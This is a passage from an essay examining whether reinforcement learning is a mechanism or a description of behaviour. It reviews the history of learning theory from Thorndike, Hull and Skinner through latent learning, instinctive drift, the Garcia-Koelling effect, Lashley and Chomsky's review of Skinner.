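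The opposite mistake is to assume that a tangled network contains nothing explicit. *Questioning Foundations*, a chapter of a cognitive psychology textbook, describes a dispute about this. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to turn English verbs into the past tense, and suggested that a mechanism could produce rule-like behaviour without representing a rule. However, they had not examined the network's structure to check. Other researchers later trained a network to judge logical arguments, examined its structure, and found standard rules of logic there. Neither rule-following behaviour nor a tangled structure is strong evidence about whether a network represents a rule explicitly.

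*A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* describes a similar, ongoing debate among neuroscientists over whether neurons and their connections do the computing, or whether one has to look at how the activity of a whole population changes over time. In the strongest form of the population view, these patterns of change are the explanation, and there is little need to identify separate parts. Loosemore's demand for explicit links would by definition rule out a system that worked this way, even if it learned from prediction errors.

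### Mechanism and scope

Cruise control has a real mechanism that compares a car's speed with a target and adjusts the engine. It does not choose the route, and on a winding road it may have little effect. Whether a mechanism exists is a separate question from how much it controls, but Loosemore's functional position combines the two. Separating them gives four claims.

| | Description | Mechanism |
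|---|---|---|
| Local | A person's choices between two slot machines follow the curve of a value-learning model. | A circuit in the brain stores and updates values that affect those choices. |
| Global | Everything the person does fits the pursuit of some reward. | Values updated by reward control everything the person does. |

The global description has almost no content if the theorist may choose the reward after seeing the behaviour, as with the agent that always turns left. Loosemore is really arguing against the global mechanism. The local mechanism is equally a claim about how the brain works, and it could be true even if his whole case against the global mechanism succeeds.

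*Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* distinguishes local from global reinforcement learning on grounds of scope. It argues that reinforcement learning works when the reward signal is clear and the behaviours to choose among are fairly short and few, but that at the global level rewards are almost impossible to find and the possible courses of action are enormously long and numerous. Testing this requires evidence about how far a reward mechanism's influence extends, which discovering the mechanism would not provide.

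### Four tests

These arguments suggest four questions to ask of any claim that a brain or a program works by reinforcement learning.

1. *Do the model's variables correspond to identifiable states?* The parts that a theory names should have stable properties, and researchers should be able to detect them reliably and intervene on them, according to *Pseudo‐mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*. The state may be a pattern across many units. A correlation is only a start, because an action's value and the probability of choosing it usually rise together. A neuron that seems to track one may really be tracking the other.

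2. *Does intervening on those states change behaviour as predicted?* Damage to almost any part of a car will stop it, so it is not enough that behaviour gets worse. The prediction should be specific. Artificially raising the stored value of an action should make the animal more likely to choose it straight away. Artificially adding a prediction error after a choice should change later choices, since the present one is already over.

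3. *Does the model predict behaviour in new conditions?* Researchers should fix the parameters first and then change the situation. Craver describes experiments in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a small trap in its floor. Only three of seven learned to avoid the trap, apparently by always inserting the stick at the end furthest from the peanut. When the experimenter turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they kept to the same rule. Their earlier success was compatible with an understanding of traps, and the new condition counted against it.

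4. *Does the model beat rivals that produce the same curves?* Suppose that a rat has learned to expect a reward of 1 from a lever, while another lever is worth 0.7. The first lever's reward then drops to 0.5. A value learner with a learning rate of 0.2 lowers its estimate to 0.9, 0.82, 0.756, 0.705 and 0.664, so after five presses the second lever looks better. A simple direct-policy learner that makes an action more likely after any positive reward would go on strengthening the first lever with every press. Both learners could have produced the same rising curve during training, and a researcher who had fitted only one of them to that curve would have had no reason to doubt it.

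## How did reinforcement become a theory of what happens inside the head?

Thorndike's law of effect began as a summary of what animals do. Over the next fifty years, some psychologists turned it into an account of hidden quantities inside the animal. Others studied similar animals and plotted similar curves but wanted no such account. Loosemore claims that psychologists tried the mechanism for thirty years and failed. This can only be about the first group, yet he traces the idea to Skinner, who led the second.

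### Thorndike's cats

Thorndike started experimenting because he distrusted stories about clever pets. He complained in 1898 that dogs get lost hundreds of times and nobody reports it to a scientific magazine, but a dog that finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers becomes a famous anecdote. He instead shut hungry cats in boxes about 20 inches long, left food in sight outside, and timed their escapes. In one box, a cat could open the door by pulling a wire loop six inches above the floor. Other boxes had a button, a string or a lever, and two of them required three acts.

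Most of the cats clawed, bit and squeezed at everything until something they did opened the door. On its first trial in the box with the loop, Cat 12 took 160 seconds to escape. Its next four trials took 30, 90, 60 and 15 seconds, and its twenty-fourth took 7.

These times are a record of behaviour, but Thorndike also offered an explanation. He proposed that the cat's unsuccessful impulses were gradually "stamped out" and the successful one was "stamped in by the resulting pleasure". In his account, the pleasure strengthened a connection between the sense-impression of the box's interior and an impulse to act, and that connection included no representation of the food.

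Some of his own results did not fit this well. He let several cats out of one box whenever they licked themselves, and they came to lick almost as soon as he put them in, although licking did not itself open the door. Stamping in would explain that. But the lick then shrank to a quick turn of the head with the tongue out, and if he did not open the door after a feeble lick, the cat did not immediately try again, as it would have done with a latch. Thorndike admitted that he could explain neither fact. Even in 1898, his account made the strength of a connection depend on more than the reward that followed. He thought that cats learned the loop more easily than the button because they attended to what they were doing when they clawed at the loop, whereas they usually turned the button in a vague scrabble.

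By 1911 Thorndike had replaced pleasure with his behavioural definition of satisfaction and moved the connections into the nervous system. He now defined the strength of a connection as the "intimacy" of a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. He suggested that each cell maintains the intimacy of junctions that favour its own life processes, such as taking in food and getting rid of waste, and weakens those that hinder them. The law of effect and a law of exercise, by which repetition alone strengthens a connection, were supposed to explain all learning. On this account, a child learns to talk because people reward the bits of babble that sound like words. The theory covered the whole mind, but nobody could use it to calculate anything.

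### Hull's equations

Clark Hull, an engineer turned psychologist at Yale, supplied the calculations. He took Newton's mechanics as his model and wanted to derive the behaviour of mammals from a short list of postulates. *Principles of Behavior* (1943) is the main statement of his system. *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, a revision he completed in 1949, increased the number of postulates from sixteen to eighteen.

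Hull's system defines reward by bodily need. Food rewards a hungry rat because it reduces the sensory signals that accompany hunger. When a response occurs together with a stimulus and the need then falls, the stimulus becomes more likely to evoke the response. The size of this learned tendency is the *habit strength*, H, which grows with the number of rewarded trials, N:

H = 1 − 10^(−aN)

The constant a sets the speed of learning. Under the equation, each rewarded trial closes a fixed share of the gap between the present strength and the maximum of 1. If a is about 0.097, the share is a fifth, and habit strength grows from 0 to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.488. These are the same numbers as in the earlier example of value learning with a learning rate of 0.2.

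A strong habit does not guarantee a response, because the rat may not be hungry. Hull therefore added *drive*, which depends on the animal's current need. By his estimate, drive rises for about 59 hours without food and then falls as starvation weakens the animal. He also added *incentive*, which grows with the weight of the food on offer. The product is the *reaction potential*, the momentary tendency to respond:

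reaction potential = drive × incentive × habit strength × stimulus intensity × delay factor

The delay factor shrinks as the reward comes later. Suppose habit strength is 0.8, incentive is 0.5, and the last two factors are 1. A very hungry rat with a drive of 1 has a reaction potential of 0.4. A less hungry rat with a drive of 0.5 has a reaction potential of 0.2, and a rat with no drive has 0, however well it has learned. Hull assumed that a response occurs only when its reaction potential is above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, only the very hungry rat presses the lever. When two incompatible responses are both above the threshold, the one with the higher reaction potential occurs. Reaction potentials also vary randomly from moment to moment, so the same response does not occur every time.

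In 1943 Hull had treated the amount and delay of reward as part of habit strength. If they are separate factors instead, a smaller pellet can reduce a trained rat's reaction potential without weakening anything it has learned.

Hull's habit and a stored value grow along the same curve, but only the stored value falls when the reward stops. A value learner gets a negative prediction error and lowers its estimate. In Hull's system, the habit stays the same, but each response leaves behind some *inhibition*, which reduces the reaction potential and fades with time. A rat that has stopped pressing should therefore start again after a rest, without any new reward. A value learner that updates only on trials would not, because its estimate stays the same during the rest.

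### From equations to nerves

Hull wrote as if much of this happened in nerves and muscles. He proposed that a stimulus started an impulse that strengthened for about 0.45 seconds and then faded, and that impulses active together altered one another. He also suggested that inhibition wore off because the bloodstream carried away an inhibitory substance. *Control* (Mills, 1998), a history of behaviourism, describes a belief in biological machinery as the hidden force behind Hull's theorising. Staddon's *Behaviorism* calls the attempts of Hull's school "clumsy and prematurely physiological". The complaint is fair, because the equations came from timing and counting what animals did.

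Hull also tried to explain expectation. A rat running through a maze seems to expect food at the end, but a habit connects a stimulus only to a response. Hull proposed that this expectation is a small amount of eating that begins before the rat reaches the food. Chewing and salivating normally happen at the food, but parts of these responses can occur without it, and the rat learns to produce them in response to earlier parts of the maze. This is the *fractional anticipatory goal response*. It produces sensations, which can become linked to the next turn as any other stimulus can.

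Another principle explained how a reward could strengthen earlier actions in a chain. A neutral stimulus that regularly occurs with a reward becomes rewarding itself, so a click that always comes just before a pellet can strengthen whatever the rat did before the click. TD learning handles delay in a similar way, by giving value to states that lead to reward.

Loosemore's "single wire with a strength number on it" therefore describes Thorndike's theory of the cat better than Hull's theory of the rat. Hull added four multipliers, a stock of inhibition and a chewing response that starts before the rat reaches the food. Loosemore would call most of this extra machinery, but reward still helps explain the parts that follow the same law of learning as the rest of the system. The early chewing, for example, is a habit that depends on the food.

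His complaint is stronger when applied to how Hull's system developed. When a deduction failed, Hull revised a postulate or looked for a law he had missed, then fitted a new equation to the best data he could find. Any science has to do something like this, but Hull's last postulate allowed the constants to vary between species, individuals, and states of the same individual. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Psychology and Mathematics* argues that the system had too many constants and was too complex for rigorous prediction.

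### Skinner's refusal

Skinner thought that psychologists should not have been looking for such a mechanism. In *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?* (1950), he used "theory" for any explanation that appeals to events at another level of observation, described in different terms. He identified three kinds of learning theory, which appealed to synapses, to mental events such as expecting food, or to a conceptual system that could be neither seen nor felt. He joked that for the last kind, CNS stood for "Conceptual Nervous System".

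Skinner's main objection to explaining behaviour by mental states such as expectation was that it postpones the problem. If a rat runs because it expects food, psychologists have to explain the expectation, which is at least as hard as explaining the running. Meanwhile, they feel they have made progress and stop looking for the conditions that control behaviour. Skinner preferred to measure how often an animal responds and find out what changes the rate.

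Skinner described a classroom demonstration in which the experimenter gives a pigeon food whenever its head rises above a mark on the opposite wall, and keeps moving the mark up. Within minutes the pigeon is walking about with its head as high as it will go. Skinner wrote that anyone who has seen this "knows that the Law of Effect is no theory", only a procedure for making a response more likely.

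He used the same approach to test the idea of inhibition. He put a pigeon in a jacket that left only its head and neck free, and varied how far it had to stretch to peck a key. If hard pecks built up more inhibition than easy ones, the bird should have stayed slow for a while after the key moved closer, but it sped up at once.

So Skinner is a poor choice as the founder of the mechanism that Loosemore attacks. In 1938 he insisted that a drive was not a state of a brain centre and that such terms merely grouped observations. If any psychologists tried reinforcement learning "functionally", in Loosemore's sense, Hull did, from his first papers on the subject in 1929 until his death in 1952, and his followers continued. Loosemore could still argue that Skinner claimed too much for reinforcement as a description, but that would be an objection to the scope of Skinner's claims, which was certainly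 large. To the objection that people do not choose careers or marry often enough for these to have a rate, Skinner answered that they are not single responses and that psychologists should study the smaller units that compose them. He did not say what the units of choosing a career were. Loosemore's student, who lives in poverty for years at college for the sake of a later job, is a hard case for Skinner too.

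One of Skinner's own findings also shows the limits of describing only behaviour. He trained pigeons to peck at a pattern, then kept some of them away from it for four years. When he showed the pattern again, one bird pecked exactly the right spot within two seconds, then pecked about 700 times in an hour without reward. Something inside that pigeon had lasted four years. Skinner did not deny this, but he left it to other sciences to study, and his rules would have been the same whatever they found.

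### Is the law of effect circular?

If the law of effect is only a procedure, it may seem to have no content. We say the pigeon raises its head because food is a reinforcer, but we call food a reinforcer because the pigeon raises its head. In his review *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, Postman (1947) considered this circularity a crucial problem and found that psychologists still hotly disputed reinforcement.

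Paul Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, answered that experimenters can identify a reinforcer in one situation and test it in another. Suppose an experimenter finds that food makes a pigeon raise its head more often, and so calls food a reinforcer. The experimenter can then predict that food will also make the bird peck a key or turn in a circle more often. These predictions could fail, so the law is not true by definition. Meehl called the claim that reinforcers carry over between situations the *weak* law of effect. The *strong* law adds that all strengthening of learned responses involves a reinforcer of this kind.

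Neither the weak law nor the strong law specifies a mechanism. Skinner's demonstrations support the weak law. Hull's system depends on the strong one, because in it habits grow only when reward reduces a need. An animal that learned its way around a maze without any reward would refute the strong law but not the weak one.

### One curve, several theories

In the early 1950s Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller, and separately William Estes, took up the mathematics of learning without Hull's physiology. As Flood (1952), in *On Stochastic Learning Theory*, summarised their approach, a learner has a fixed set of possible responses, each with a probability. The probabilities for the next trial depend on the present ones, on the response the learner makes, and on the event that follows it. In the simplest version, a reward changes the probability p of the response it follows by

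new p = p + θ(1 − p)

where θ (theta) is a constant between 0 and 1. A rat that starts by turning right half the time, and finds food on its first three right turns, goes from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.68 and 0.744 if θ is 0.2. Each reward closes a fifth of the remaining gap, which is Hull's rule for habits. But Hull's number measures a state inside the rat that may produce no behaviour at all if the animal has just eaten. Here the number is the chance of a right turn. Bush and Mosteller (1953), in *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning*, applied their model to rats in a maze, dogs learning to avoid something unpleasant, and people learning words or choosing between two options. A single equation could cover such different learners partly because it made no claim about their insides.

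Estes reached a similar equation by a different route. He imagined the situation as a collection of small stimulus elements, each attached to one response. On every trial the learner samples some of them, and a reward attaches the whole sample to the correct response. Suppose that 50 of 100 elements already favour turning right, and that the rat samples a fifth of them each time. On average, the first rewarded trial switches 10 of the other 50 to the right turn, the second switches 8, and the third 6.4. The share favouring a right turn is again 60%, then 68%, then 74.4%. In special cases, the model in *Foundations of Linear Models* is the same as both Bush and Mosteller's and the one derived from Estes's sampling.

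The elements were conceptual, and Estes could use them without finding them in the brain. But they do suggest a hidden process, so his work is harder to classify as descriptive than Bush and Mosteller's.

The same curve could come from animals that never learn gradually. Suppose a large group of rats all start by guessing, and each rewarded trial gives a rat that is still guessing a one-in-five chance of suddenly learning to turn right for good. The group would turn right 60%, 68% and 74.4% of the time after one, two and three rewarded trials, although no single rat improved by degrees. Skinner had warned against curves that averaged many readings, because they could show a smooth process that no individual went through.

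These theories differ in their predictions for other conditions. If the rat's hunger changes, Hull can keep the hidden habit fixed and alter only the drive. Someone who has recorded only the probability of a right turn has to measure it again or add a rule about hunger. Skinner found such a rule. He stopped rewarding two groups of rats for pressing a lever, then tested one group when very hungry and the other when less hungry. The less hungry rats pressed more slowly, but multiplying their response curve by a constant made it closely match the hungrier group's. Hull's multiplication of habit by drive would predict roughly the same result, but Skinner stated the rule without assuming a drive inside the rat.

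Skinner looked forward to a formal summary of the data in as few terms as possible, but thought that psychologists were not ready for it. So many variables affected learning that an equation would need many arbitrary constants, and a good fit would then be "a matter of course". This is the same complaint as the one about epicycles, though Loosemore treats Skinner as the start of the trouble.

### Intervening variables and hypothetical constructs

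MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) had already given psychologists a way to distinguish these uses of a number. They proposed the term *intervening variables* for concepts like electrical resistance, which describes only how much current a given voltage will produce in a wire. They proposed *hypothetical constructs* for concepts like the electron, which is supposed to exist and whose existence does not follow from any set of meter readings.

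An intervening variable only groups measured quantities together, so it is correct if the measured relationships hold. A hypothetical construct has "surplus meaning" beyond those quantities. It could be false even if every equation fits, because something else might produce the same data.

Hull's system contained both intervening variables and hypothetical constructs. In *Principles of Behavior*, habit strength was a function of the number of rewards, their amount, their delay, and the timing of stimulus and response. MacCorquodale and Meehl pointed out that one could multiply out Hull's terms and regroup them in fifteen ways without changing any prediction. As pure mathematics, habit strength was a name for one of these groupings, and so an intervening variable. If Hull also meant some lasting state of the rat's nerves, he was proposing a hypothetical construct and needed evidence beyond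 the equations' fit to the data. The anticipatory goal response was a hypothetical construct from the beginning, since it referred to small movements that the rat might or might not make, and the psychologist Neal Miller had already found some direct evidence that it makes them.

Behavioural evidence alone can still show that an intervening variable fails. Hull made the speed of a response, its probability and its persistence without reward all depend on reaction potential, so they should rise and fall together. Skinner reported that well-fed pigeons sometimes did not respond, but that when they did, they were about as quick as usual. If that holds generally, a single value of reaction potential cannot determine both the speed and the probability of a response.

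MacCorquodale and Meehl also described the slip that Loosemore complains about in the use of "reward", but their example was Freud's "libido". A writer introduces "libido" as a general name for sexual needs, which is harmless. Later the writer explains symptoms by saying that the libido flows, gets dammed up and returns to earlier channels. The writer is now treating libido as a real thing without having argued that it is one, and the nervous system has no pipes for it to flow through.

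But the two distinctions are not the same. A specific rule must tie an intervening variable to specific measurements, so many of the loose descriptions that Loosemore allows would not qualify. His functional position is also narrower than a hypothetical construct, because it requires the mechanism to dominate behaviour. MacCorquodale and Meehl classified concepts one at a time and left open how much of the mind each controls, so an anticipatory goal response could be real even if it mattered only in mazes.

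They were also much more willing to accept hidden mechanisms. They called Hull's anticipatory responses extremely fruitful, and asked only that a hypothetical construct have some chance of being true and not conflict with what is known in neighbouring sciences. It was enough for something in the nervous system to have the same formal pattern as the theory, whatever picture the theorist had in mind. They did not require explicit links, each with a single number.

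## Which findings told against reinforcement as the explanation of all learning?

When Meehl stated the strong law of effect in 1950, psychologists had already been arguing for twenty years about rats that seemed to violate it by learning a maze without any reward. Later critics attacked other assumptions, and a finding that refutes one assumption may not affect the others.

### Mazes without food

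Hugh Blodgett, a student of the Berkeley psychologist Edward Tolman, who became Hull's main rival, reported the first of these experiments in 1929. Blodgett's hungry rats ran once a day through a maze with six choice points. One group found food at the end from the first day. Another group found none there for six days and ate only later, in their home cages, and their errors barely fell. On the seventh day they found food in the maze, and within a couple of runs they made about as few errors as the rats that had eaten there all week. If food had to strengthen every correct turn, one or two meals should not have reduced their errors so much.

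Tolman and Charles Honzik published a similar experiment in 1930, using a maze with fourteen choice points. *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* plots their results for three groups of hungry rats over 22 days. One group always found food, one never did, and one found it only from day 11. Ormrod (2008) points out that the third group then equalled and even surpassed the rats fed from the start. Psychologists called this *latent learning* because the rats showed what they had learned only once they had a reason to use it.

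But Ormrod also notes that the unfed rats had improved somewhat before any food appeared. Hull's followers could reply that these rats were rewarded when an experimenter lifted them out of the maze and took them home after each run, which might have been enough to build a habit. Hull's later equations, in which incentive is separate from habit, then explain the sudden improvement when food was introduced. Suppose that at some junction the correct turn has a habit strength of 0.7 and the wrong turn 0.5. Multiplied by a drive of 1 and an incentive of 0.1, these give reaction potentials of 0.07 and 0.05, so close that random variation often leads the rat to take the wrong turn. Food raises the incentive to 0.6, and the potentials become 0.42 and 0.30. The gap is now six times as wide, so the rat makes fewer errors, though neither habit has changed.

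This works only if leaving a maze is a reinforcer. By Meehl's standard, someone would have to show that it also strengthens responses elsewhere. Kenneth Spence, whom *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes as perhaps the most prominent psychologist in Hull's tradition, eventually gave up the strong law, though he kept most of Hull's system. By 1956 he held that habits of this kind grow through practice alone and that reward affects only incentive.

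Some experiments also went against Tolman. In 1946 Spence and Ronald Lippitt let thirsty rats run in a Y-shaped maze with water at one end and food at the other. Later, when the rats were hungry instead of thirsty, they still went first to the side where they had found water. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (2006), Robert Jensen reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and criticised them for claiming that behavioural theories had no account of latent learning and that it proved beyond doubt that reinforcement is unnecessary.

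An experiment by Wilfred Brogden in 1939 is harder to explain by reinforcement. Brogden presented a bell and a light together to dogs 200 times, with no food or shock. He then used one of the two as a signal for a shock to the paw, until the dog lifted its paw at the signal. The other, which had never come before a shock, also made dogs lift the paw. They must have connected the bell with the light during the first stage, when no response was being rewarded. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) concludes from work by Tolman, Brogden and others that learning does not depend entirely on direct reinforcement.

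### Maps and turns

If rats learn a maze without reward, they may be learning its layout. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, everyone in the debate accepted that rats made fewer errors and ran faster with experience, and disagreed only about the cause. In *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), Tolman wrote that he thought the brain turns incoming signals into a rough map of the surroundings and uses it to choose a route. He compared his opponents' view of the rat to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements.

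Tolman's most famous evidence came from an experiment in which he, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish trained rats to cross a round table, enter an alley and follow a roundabout route to food. They then blocked the alley and opened eighteen new paths that fanned out from the table. More than a third of the rats took a shortcut, choosing the path that ended within inches of where the food had been. A habit of making the old turns could not explain this choice. But a lamp near the food had been on throughout, so the rats may have headed for the light. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* also describes several later studies that failed to reproduce the result.

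Tolman's group also used a maze shaped like a plus sign to test whether rats learn places more readily than turns. The rats started sometimes from the north arm and sometimes from the south. For one group, the food was always in the same place, so the correct turn depended on the starting point. For the other, the food moved so that a right turn always led to it. The first group learned much faster, and Tolman concluded that learning places comes more naturally to rats than learning turns. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) recounts the history of this maze.

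Blodgett and a colleague got the opposite result. They always started the rats from the same arm and put the food in the same place, with a reflective disc outside the maze as the only landmark. Then they moved the disc to the other side of the room. A rat that had been using the disc to find the food should have changed direction, but most rats made their usual turn. Goodman points out that even running towards a single disc could be a simple habit, so the experiment was a poor test of whether rats learn maps.

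Psychologists argued about this for a decade. In 1957 Frank Restle reviewed the experiments and concluded that rats use whatever cues are available and are not by nature either place learners or turn learners. They tend to learn places in a room full of visible objects and turns in a bare one. When rats could get the food either way, most went to the familiar place after a little training but made the familiar turn after a lot. Later research connected the two kinds of learning with different parts of the brain. The controversy therefore left Hull's stimulus–response habits as one of at least two things that a rat can learn.

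The results were better evidence against Hull than for a map in the head. MacCorquodale and Meehl wrote in 1954 that Tolman's experiments were a problem for the stimulus–response theorists, but that the maps were more metaphor than theory. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that Tolman never meant them as pictures stored in the rat. On this interpretation, a map was a way for psychologists to depict the causes of behaviour, and Tolman was continuing an old dispute among behaviourists about how much psychology should rely on physiology. He hardly mentioned the maps in the last twelve years of his career. So "the rat has a map" can be a description or a claim about mechanism, just as "the rat does reinforcement learning" can.

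### Animals that stopped doing what paid

Nearly all of this evidence came from rats. Mills finds that behaviourists took their data almost entirely from two species of rat and one of pigeon, and tended to believe that learning controlled everything important in animal behaviour. Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner, ran a business that trained animals for zoos, fairs and television commercials. Over fourteen years they used his methods to condition more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. The methods mostly worked, but *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes cases where they failed.

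One raccoon had to put coins in a metal box to get food. It managed a single coin, though it was reluctant to let go. When it had to deposit two, it spent seconds or minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without letting go, and the rubbing and dipping got worse although they brought no food. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" and did so eagerly for weeks or months. Then pig after pig began to drop the coin, root at it, toss it in the air and drop it again. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and did not earn enough food in a day. The Brelands suspected that the pigs were not hungry enough, but making them hungrier strengthened the rooting and tossing.

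These animals were drifting towards the ways their species handle food in nature, as when a pig roots in soil or a raccoon rubs the shell off a crayfish. The Brelands called this *instinctive drift* and considered it "a clear and utter failure of conditioning theory". They blamed the assumptions that an animal arrives in the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that an animal can learn any response to any stimulus about equally well. Their report describes cases without control groups and gives no rate for most of the failures. Still, the pigs are difficult to explain with any theory in which reward alone selects behaviour, because they already knew a quick way to get food and moved to a slower one that earned less.

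Reward still affected behaviour, however. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) thought the cases looked more like Pavlov's conditioning than like the law of effect. The coin regularly came before food, so the pig began to treat it like food. On this account, the pig learned from the same meals to link both the coin and the act of carrying it with food, and the first link interfered with the second.

### Bright, noisy water

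The clearest evidence that some connections are easier to learn than others came from laboratory rats. John Garcia and Robert Koelling (1966) gave rats saccharin-flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise whenever they licked it. They then made some rats ill, with radiation or a drug, and gave others a shock to the feet. Later they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, while the shocked rats avoided the light and noise much more than the taste.

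The reversal matters, as Domjan (2015) explains in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, because if only the ill rats had taken part, one could say that taste is simply easier to notice. If the speed of learning were one positive number for the cue multiplied by another for the consequence, taste would need a bigger cue number than light, because rats learn faster about taste when the consequence is illness. But they learn faster about light when the consequence is shock, which would require light to have the bigger number. Both cannot be true, so the speed of learning depends on the particular pairing of cue and consequence.

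Several journals rejected the paper. Garcia (1981) recalled that some reviewers complained of too many treatments and others of too few. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets and found that rats connected shock with the size of the pellets and illness with their taste.

A better criticism was that neither experiment had a control group. Shock might make rats wary of any light or noise, and illness might make them wary of any taste, even if they hadn't connected the cue with what followed it. Domjan and Van Miller found that such effects exist but fade within hours. They then gave the conditioned rats both shock and illness, a day apart, so that the groups differed only in which of the two had followed the cue. In tests days later, rats that had tasted saccharin before the illness refused almost all of it, and those that had seen a light before the shock avoided the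 light just as strongly. Rats that had tasted saccharin before shock or seen a light before illness showed no sign of learning.

These results refute the assumption that animals can learn to associate any cue equally well with any consequence, but they do not refute learning from consequences. A learner that uses its prediction errors to correct its predictions could produce the same results if evolution had given it a different learning rate for each pairing of cue and consequence.

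### The order of words and finger strokes

A rat in a maze might learn a sequence of turns as a chain, with the sensations from each turn triggering the next. In *The Problem of Serial Order in Behavior* (1951), the neuropsychologist Karl Lashley argued that skilled action and speech cannot work this way. Someone who spelled "banana" using only a link from each letter to the next would rely on the links b to a, a to n, and n to a. Each is correct, but the speller has no cue to stop after the third "a".

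A theorist can make each link depend on several earlier letters, but Lashley had other evidence. A pianist's fingers can strike sixteen keys a second in a changing order, leaving about 60 milliseconds between strokes. Lashley judged that too short for the sensation of one stroke to reach the brain and trigger the next. He also collected typing errors in which a letter appears too early. A chain should not produce these errors, because nothing has triggered that letter yet. The typist must already have several letters prepared, and something separate must put them in order.

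Lashley's argument was more about how action is structured than how people learn it. Reward might still strengthen a whole plan, and a defender of reinforcement could count a practised piano passage as a single response, but the theory would then not explain how the brain assembles the passage. Loosemore's complaint about extra machinery is strongest here, because the mechanism that orders the actions explains most of the performance and a reward link explains hardly any of it.

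### Chomsky's dilemma

Skinner extended his approach to language in *Verbal Behavior* (1957), which the linguist Noam Chomsky reviewed in 1959. Chomsky argued that words like "stimulus" and "reinforcement" have fairly definite meanings in a laboratory, where the experimenter chooses the light and the food pellet and counts the lever presses. Skinner used the same words for conversation, where nobody controls any of these things.

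Skinner gave the example of a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch", a response he said was controlled by subtle properties of the picture. Chomsky replied that the person might have said that it clashed with the wallpaper, that it was hanging too low, or that it brought back last summer's camping trip. Skinner could name a stimulus for each remark, but only after hearing it.

Chomsky found the same looseness in Skinner's use of "reinforcement". Skinner wrote of people who talk to themselves because of the reinforcement they receive, and of writers who are reinforced by their effect on future readers. Such a reinforcer need not reach the person at all. Chomsky concluded that saying somebody "is reinforced by" something had come to mean that they want it, like it or hope for it. Skinner's terms cover almost nothing in language if we take them literally, and they cover everything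 only if we take them so loosely that they add nothing to the ordinary vocabulary of wanting and believing.

Chomsky, like Loosemore, objects that a technical term keeps its scientific credibility after losing the meaning it had in the laboratory. But Chomsky was attacking Skinner's literal use of the term, which Loosemore would class as a harmless description. Chomsky's review suggests that descriptions can fail too, either because they are false of most speech or because they fit anything a person might say. The review therefore counts against the claim that reinforcement describes all behaviour as well as the claim that it is the mechanism behind all behaviour, but it gives no direct evidence about whether a value-learning circuit exists.

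Kenneth MacCorquodale published the best-known defence of Skinner in 1970. He answered that *Verbal Behavior* offered the hypothesis that laws found in the laboratory also govern speech, and that scientists routinely extend laws to new settings before they can test them there. He thought the painting example proved little, because many causes act on a speaker at once. The speaker's history and company, as well as the picture, could make "Dutch" more likely than a remark about the wallpaper. He also complained that much of the review was aimed at other behaviourists, since Skinner, unlike Hull, did not hold that reinforcers work by reducing a need.

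MacCorquodale was right on this last point, and latent learning is likewise more of a problem for Hull than for Skinner. MacCorquodale's defence of the hypothesis is weaker. It shows that Skinner's account could be tested in principle, but a hypothesis about all of language needs some evidence from language, and Skinner had mostly interpreted examples. MacCorquodale also did not explain in any detail how people produce and understand sentences they have not encountered before.

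### Rewards that come years late

In *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, Loosemore gives a different explanation for the collapse. The paper's account of the main reason psychologists rejected behaviourism around 1960 begins with the delay between a decision and its reward. The student gets a good job a decade after deciding to go to college. Someone who makes one notable choice every waking hour makes more than 58,000 in ten years. If the job strengthened them all equally, the decision to go to college would get no more credit than a choice of sandwich. If it strengthened only the most recent, the credit would go to signing the contract.

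Behaviourists knew about this problem and measured it. In 1948 Robert Grice trained rats to choose a white alley over a black one, and tried to remove every cue that might bridge the gap between the choice and the food. Even half a second's delay slowed learning considerably. With a delay of ten seconds, most of the rats failed to learn in more than a thousand trials. Spence and others took such results to mean that delayed reward works through events closer to the action that have become rewarding themselves, like the click before a food pellet. This explanation fitted the theory and was reasonable for a rat in a maze, but nobody showed that it could account for delays of a decade in human life.

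Garcia's rats posed the opposite problem for the theory, because they learned when it implied that they should not. They came to avoid a taste even when illness followed hours later. Domjan reports that nobody has found learning with delays of four to six hours in other situations, so one can treat taste aversion as an exception.

Delay was a real weakness, but probably not the main reason for behaviourism's collapse. The disputes over latent learning and place learning were about what animals learn, Lashley's argument was about order, and Chomsky's was mainly about what Skinner's terms meant. Garcia's results on long delays appeared in 1966, too late to cause a collapse that Loosemore dates to about 1960. Staddon, himself a behaviourist, blames the collapse on philosophical flaws and concealed ideologies, and says cognitive psychology attracted people as an alternative to a behaviourism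 hostile to theory. This is nearly the opposite of Loosemore's account, in which behaviourists kept adding theory to save a bad mechanism.

The student's choice would be hard to explain by reinforcement even if the good job came the next morning, because nobody goes to college often enough to learn that choice by trial and error. This difficulty is closer to Chomsky's point about new sentences than to the effect of delayed reward on Grice's rats.

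### The claims that fall

The strong law of effect, which holds that all learning requires reinforcement, is false. Brogden's dogs learned without a reinforcer, and Spence dropped the requirement from Hull's system. Learning also consists of more than one kind of link, since a rat can learn both a place and a turn, and the Brelands' pigs learned about the coin as well as about carrying it. Garcia and Koelling's results show that these links do not form equally easily between every cue and every consequence.

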